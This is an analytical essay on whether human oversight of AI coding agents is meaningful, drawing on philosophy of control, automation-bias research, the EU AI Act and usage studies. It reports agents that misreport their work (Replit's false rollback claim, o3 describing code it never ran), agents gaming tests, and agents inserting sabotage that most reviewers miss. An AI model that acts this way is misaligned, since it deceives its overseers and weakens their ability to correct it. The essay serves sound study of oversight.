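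A single case can prove that something is possible. Transluce's report, for example, showed that a model can describe running a program it never ran. Cases can also show how an error survives. o3's excuse that it had made a copying mistake would have fitted a real mistake equally well. But we can't learn from individual cases how common an error is, or what would have happened with a different user.

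Failures are also more likely to be written up than successes. A developer whose agent fixes a bug quickly has little reason to publish the transcript, whereas a deleted database is news. The AI Incident Database, which includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), collects things that went wrong, so searching it won't turn up sessions that went well. Repeated coverage can also make one incident look like many. Most press accounts of the Replit deletion draw on the same few posts by Lemkin, so five accounts provide much less than five times the evidence of one.

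Even a very rare failure can produce enough stories to make agents look reckless. If one session in 100,000 (an invented rate) ended with an agent destroying data and misreporting whether the data could be recovered, the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied would have included about four such cases in seven months.

Companies that sell AI tools have the opposite incentive, to report successes, and their demonstrations tend to go suspiciously smoothly. We can't assume this cancels out the bias towards reporting failures, because we don't know the size of either bias.

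Published failures are also ones that somebody caught. Lemkin tried the rollback, Transluce knew that o3 couldn't run code, and The Wheel's developer knew how the app loaded its data. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the story would have been about a lost database, and the false claim about the rollback might have gone unnoticed.

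## What makes human oversight of a debugging agent meaningful

Being the human in charge helped Lemkin only because he could test the agent's claim about the rollback, and did.

Human oversight is *meaningful* when the person can find out what matters, can change the outcome, and does both in practice. Most of the theory comes from arguments about weapons and government decisions. There is now some evidence on how people oversee coding agents, and part of it suggests that they do it poorly.

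### Being in the loop is not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that someone can be present, and able to influence part of a system, without controlling what matters. An operator who pushes a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but has too little information and too few options to control anything. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

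*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his theory, you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

Suppose you watch Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But while you were making coffee, it started to rain and the BBC switched to last year's final, which Federer also won. He goes on to win this year, so your belief is true, and you had a good reason for it. But you would have believed it even if he had lost, so you didn't know it.

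The choir's volunteer is in the same position when an agent reports "fixed" after testing the concert page on a UTC server. The page may well work, but the agent would have sent the same message if it didn't. Tracking is close to what grounding a claim requires, but it applies to all the people and machines involved, not just to one statement.

The system also has to respond to the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. An agent that works towards passing tests can do well in the same way until passing them no longer achieves what the user wants. The shop's agent, for example, produced the right total but left one mug in the cart.

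*Tracing* means that we can link the outcome to at least one human who was in a position to take responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, a developer who can't undo an agent's change at midnight may be responsible for having given the agent access to the live database that afternoon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. Before delegating a repair, a developer could reasonably check whether there is a backup and whether the tool keeps the agent's output.

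On this account, a debugging agent could be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it, because the reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators, not just those of the person at the keyboard. The agent would have to respond reliably to what the relevant people care about, including things they may never have written down.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the overseer instead. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

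| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a developer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference | The agent's change is already live |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what each action would do | The report says only "all tests pass" |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | It is the sixtieth approval request of the evening |
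| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | The deadline is tomorrow and another bug would be unwelcome |

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the stakes. For example, someone fixing a choir's website can know much less than someone fixing a hospital's.

Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to let the overseer influence the system. They also warn about role conflicts, since someone who both uses an AI's output and oversees it may have competing goals. Most developers with a coding agent are in this position, because they want the bug fixed and are also responsible for noticing if it isn't.

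On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. The shopkeeper had a stop button but lacked epistemic access, because the evidence was in raw notation on line 212, and was therefore not fully responsible for the bad repair. People's feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. If a company asks developers to approve things they can't assess, the developers may therefore come to feel that the result has little to do with them.

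### Why requiring a human often fails

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction that an agency can get around by having somebody click a button. Others require that the human have discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely. Green concludes that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies require.

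One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when nobody checks the choir's December concerts because the agent didn't mention them. In a *commission error*, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, as when a developer clears the caches at Netlify because an agent blamed them, even though the error messages name particular source files.

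Automation bias is partly a side effect of systems performing well. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn your attention to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Green cites evidence that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

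People can also override an algorithm when they shouldn't, rather than trust it too much. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were, but judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually for the worse. More overrides therefore don't necessarily improve accuracy. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some of the studies Green cites, they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

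Green also objects that these policies make a flawed system look safe to adopt and shift the blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't check that prediction on the spot, but the choir's volunteer can check the agent's work by setting a computer to New York time and looking at the page. Overseeing a debugging agent should be easier than overseeing most of the algorithms Green discusses, at least if the overseer looks at what the program does. An overseer who reads only the agent's explanation of the bug is in a position much closer to that of the people in Green's studies.

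The objection about false security applies here with little change. How developers respond to bad actions determines whether requiring their approval for every action is a safeguard or only sounds like one.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and let them halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

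Most of Sterz's conditions appear in this list in some form. Understanding and interpreting correspond to epistemic access, and reversing and stopping correspond to causal power. The list doesn't cover whether the overseer wants to do the job properly. It requires only that people be *able* to oversee the system, so a provider could comply fully even if its customers approve everything.

Stopping "in a safe state" would be hard for a coding agent. If someone stops an agent halfway through converting a database to a new format, the database may work with neither the old program nor the new one.

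Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Even then, most coding assistants will probably fall outside it. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software development isn't among them. An assistant could still count as high-risk if its provider intended it for use in one of these areas, such as grading students' programming exams.

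Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as useful for almost everything, and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines aren't binding, but on this reading a general-purpose agent that happens to write code is more likely to be classified as high-risk than a tool sold only for programming.

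The Act can also apply to the program that someone is debugging. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use. The provider would have to design the CV sorter so that people can oversee it, but this doesn't by itself make the agent that fixed a bug in it high-risk. For most debugging sessions, then, the quality of oversight depends on toolmakers, employers and developers.

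### What people approve

Toolmakers usually provided oversight through permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate doesn't establish that anyone was careless. If, hypothetically, one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who stopped every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of all commands. To test whether people read the prompts, someone has to insert a command they should refuse.

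Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by an outside company, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approving the command did no harm. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing there was worth protecting. People would presumably take more care with their employer's database, although they would also face the prompts every day for months.

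Fatigue probably explains some of the drop from 17% to 5%. But testers who clicked through without reading may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would lower the later figure even if nobody got tired. And fatigue can't explain why five in six people approved the command early on.

Anthropic had a reason to publish an unflattering picture of human review, because it was justifying its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who has no such interest, agrees in his post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real", but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

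Users' behavior on their own projects supports the same conclusion. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts switched off. Some of these users may have been working in a disposable copy of a project, where this is sensible, but others were presumably tired of the prompts.

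### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) followed how people's habits changed as they used Claude Code more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

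Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible and fits what Park and colleagues saw in their observations of developers. But interruptions could rise without anyone paying more attention, because users who switch off the approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since most of those who disliked the tool will have left.

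The increase can also be seen as small. The news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but experienced users still don't interrupt the other 91%. Many of those turns wouldn't have needed an interruption, and because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, many would have ended before the user had formed a view.

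Not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or to correct something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions to check its classifications.

### Catching errors and approving dangerous commands

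These results seem to conflict with the session logs. In the latest SWE-chat data, users push back in half of all turns, so they seem unlikely to approve a dangerous command without scrutiny.

The most likely explanation is that people judge visible results and plans better than they predict what a command will do. The volunteer can tell that the concert page is wrong just by seeing "11 June", but has to work out a command's effects from a line of text before it runs in order to refuse it. A plan is somewhere in between, because it is usually in ordinary language, concerns what the user wants, and doesn't appear every thirty seconds.

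A developer can't judge some commands from the prompt alone. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a certain program to download "model files" before running the tests. The program steals the user's data, but the command looks like routine preparation, so even a developer who read every prompt carefully would probably approve it.

But Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Many of them probably didn't read it. Repetition and difficulty may reinforce each other, since people have little reason to study prompts that they mostly can't assess and that are nearly always harmless.

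The data support this reading only moderately well. Nobody has shown the same people the same mistake as a command, as a plan and as a result, and counted how often they caught it in each form. Pushback figures include only the errors people noticed, so we can't use them to work out what share of all errors people notice. The 39% of plans that users reject may include many good plans that weren't what the users had in mind, and rejecting a plan for that reason takes no skill at spotting mistakes.

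There is also evidence that people miss errors in finished work when the errors don't show. The paper on *ParallelPilot* cites a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had put in their code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Minimal code review accounted for 67% of the failures, and plausible cover stories for another 22%. So if people are good at judging results, this applies only to results they can see on the screen. Sabotaged code that runs normally has no visible error, like the concert page that will be wrong in December.

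### Is human review the weak link?

*ParallelPilot* collects estimates that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. On these figures, an hour of one agent's output would take roughly six to nine hours to read, and some developers run several agents at once. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes how reviewers drift from supervising into rubber-stamping as output grows and human capacity doesn't. It adds that they lose their picture of how the whole system fits together, which makes the next problem harder to spot. Bainbridge made a similar argument about operators who stop running the plant.

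In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) therefore proposes that people work "on the loop" instead of in it. When an agent produces bad code, a person in the loop corrects it, while a person on the loop changes the specifications, tests and instructions so that the agent produces better code next time. For the choir, this might mean adding a permanent test that checks every concert date in both cities, in summer and in winter. Morris adds that people who insist on inspecting every line become a bottleneck, and that agents do better work when they can check it themselves.

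The opposing position, that safety still depends on developers noticing problems, is also strong. A guard against dangerous commands, whether human or automatic, looks for actions like deleting a database, but every command in the shop's bad repair was harmless in itself. No check on commands could have revealed that the warehouse packs from the cart, or whether the choir's entry was for a concert or an online rehearsal. Morris's permanent tests would help only if somebody had realised what to test.

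In the same announcement, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

Each position is right about a different kind of error. People are poor at screening a stream of commands, and there is a good case for relieving them of most of that work. But they remain the main source of knowledge about what the program is for, and they are often the first to see that it does something else. It would be a mistake to treat the tester experiment as evidence about both abilities, and to stop having people review results because they review commands badly. It would also be a mistake to keep the prompts as proof that a human is in charge.

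### Testing the proposals

Researchers and toolmakers have suggested many improvements. Five that bear on debugging look like this against the definition of meaningful oversight.

| Proposal | Can the person find out what matters? | Can the person change the outcome? | Will it happen in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure before fixing it | Yes, for the failure they reported | Only if the agent shows it before going on | Likely, if the tool insists on it |
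| Show raw output beside each claim | Yes, if they can read it | No more than before | Doubtful when the output is long |
| Have someone other than the fixer check the fix | Partly | Yes, if a failed check blocks the change | Likely, if it is automatic |
| Let the agent ask questions | Only about what the agent is unsure of | Yes, and early | Likely, because the agent waits |
| Review plans and outcomes instead of commands | Yes, for aims and visible results | Yes, if they can undo the outcome | More likely than with prompts |

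Reproducing the failure first improves tracking the most, because the volunteer's belief that the fix works then depends on whether it does, as Nozick's account requires. It doesn't help with failures that nobody has reported.

Raw output lets people check a claim without relying on another explanation, which matters because explanations have a mixed record in Green's review. It works best when both the claim and the output beside it are short. Four thousand lines of log beside the word "fixed" would technically satisfy the proposal, but they would be hard to check.

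Having a separate party check the fix deals with the role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe, because the checker has no stake in the fix being right. European law applies the same idea to remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But two people who start from the agent's diagnosis are less independent than they look. Sterz and colleagues point out that seeing a system's answer first makes people notice the evidence that fits it. They discuss letting overseers make up their own minds before they see the answer, or forcing them to spend time thinking about a case. People like such systems less, but a debugging tool could do this with little effort by asking the developer for a one-line guess at the cause before it shows the agent's.

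An agent's questions involve the human while an answer can still change the work. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% were to request diagnostic information or test results. In the latter cases, the human was again supplying observations, much as in a chat-only session.

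The weakness is that an agent asks only when it notices some uncertainty. Lemkin's agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work instead of asking whether it might. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and too many of these interruptions would become another stream of prompts.

People seem to do best at reviewing plans and outcomes. A plan for a repair should give the suspected cause and the evidence for it, because a developer who sees only "store a plain date" can approve a reasonable change to a page that was never broken. Reviewing outcomes works only when the person can still reverse them. Most agent actions seem reversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Claude estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If a tool could identify those actions reliably, it could request approval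 for about one action in 125, few enough that people might read the requests. However, the sample covers many kinds of agents, not just those that debug.

### Overseeing agents without watching them

None of this helps much if the developer is doing something else, as developers with several agents usually are. The tool *ParallelPilot* helps these developers divide up the work, logs what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents are waiting for a person. Sixteen developers tried matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised about one more agent at their busiest moments, and reported that keeping track took less effort. Fourteen preferred it to their usual set-up.

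The developers didn't feel significantly more in control, however, or more successful at redirecting agents. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. But the pattern makes sense in Sterz's terms, because the dashboard usefully showed developers that an agent needed them but gave them much less information about whether its work was right. The researchers recommend that future tools pair the overview with a quick way back to the evidence behind it.

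*Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes a tool that would give human overseers more evidence by comparing the agent's stated reasoning with the project's rules and marking the step where they conflict. The "diff" in the title is the usual display of changed lines in code review, which doesn't show how the agent arrived at them. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue. The page gets faster and the tests pass, but the agent has done this by querying the database directly, and the project's rules require all such queries to go through one particular module.

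This would have caught the catalogue problem only because someone had written down the rule. It also relies on the agent's stated reasoning matching what it did, so it is partly another form of self-report. So far it is a design with a worked example, and nobody has measured whether it helps reviewers.

Human reviewers should be able to reconstruct the main steps the agent took and recognise any that were out of bounds. If they can't, the team should treat this as a warning that its oversight has become a formality. The developer in Qiao's study who passed 112 tests without looking at any files would have triggered this warning.

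Green would go further and require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. Software teams could borrow the requirement to show that oversight works. A team could occasionally mix false reports of fixed bugs with real ones, in a copy of the project where they can do no harm, and count how many false reports its reviewers catch and how many true ones they reject. If the reviewers catch about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the team shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.
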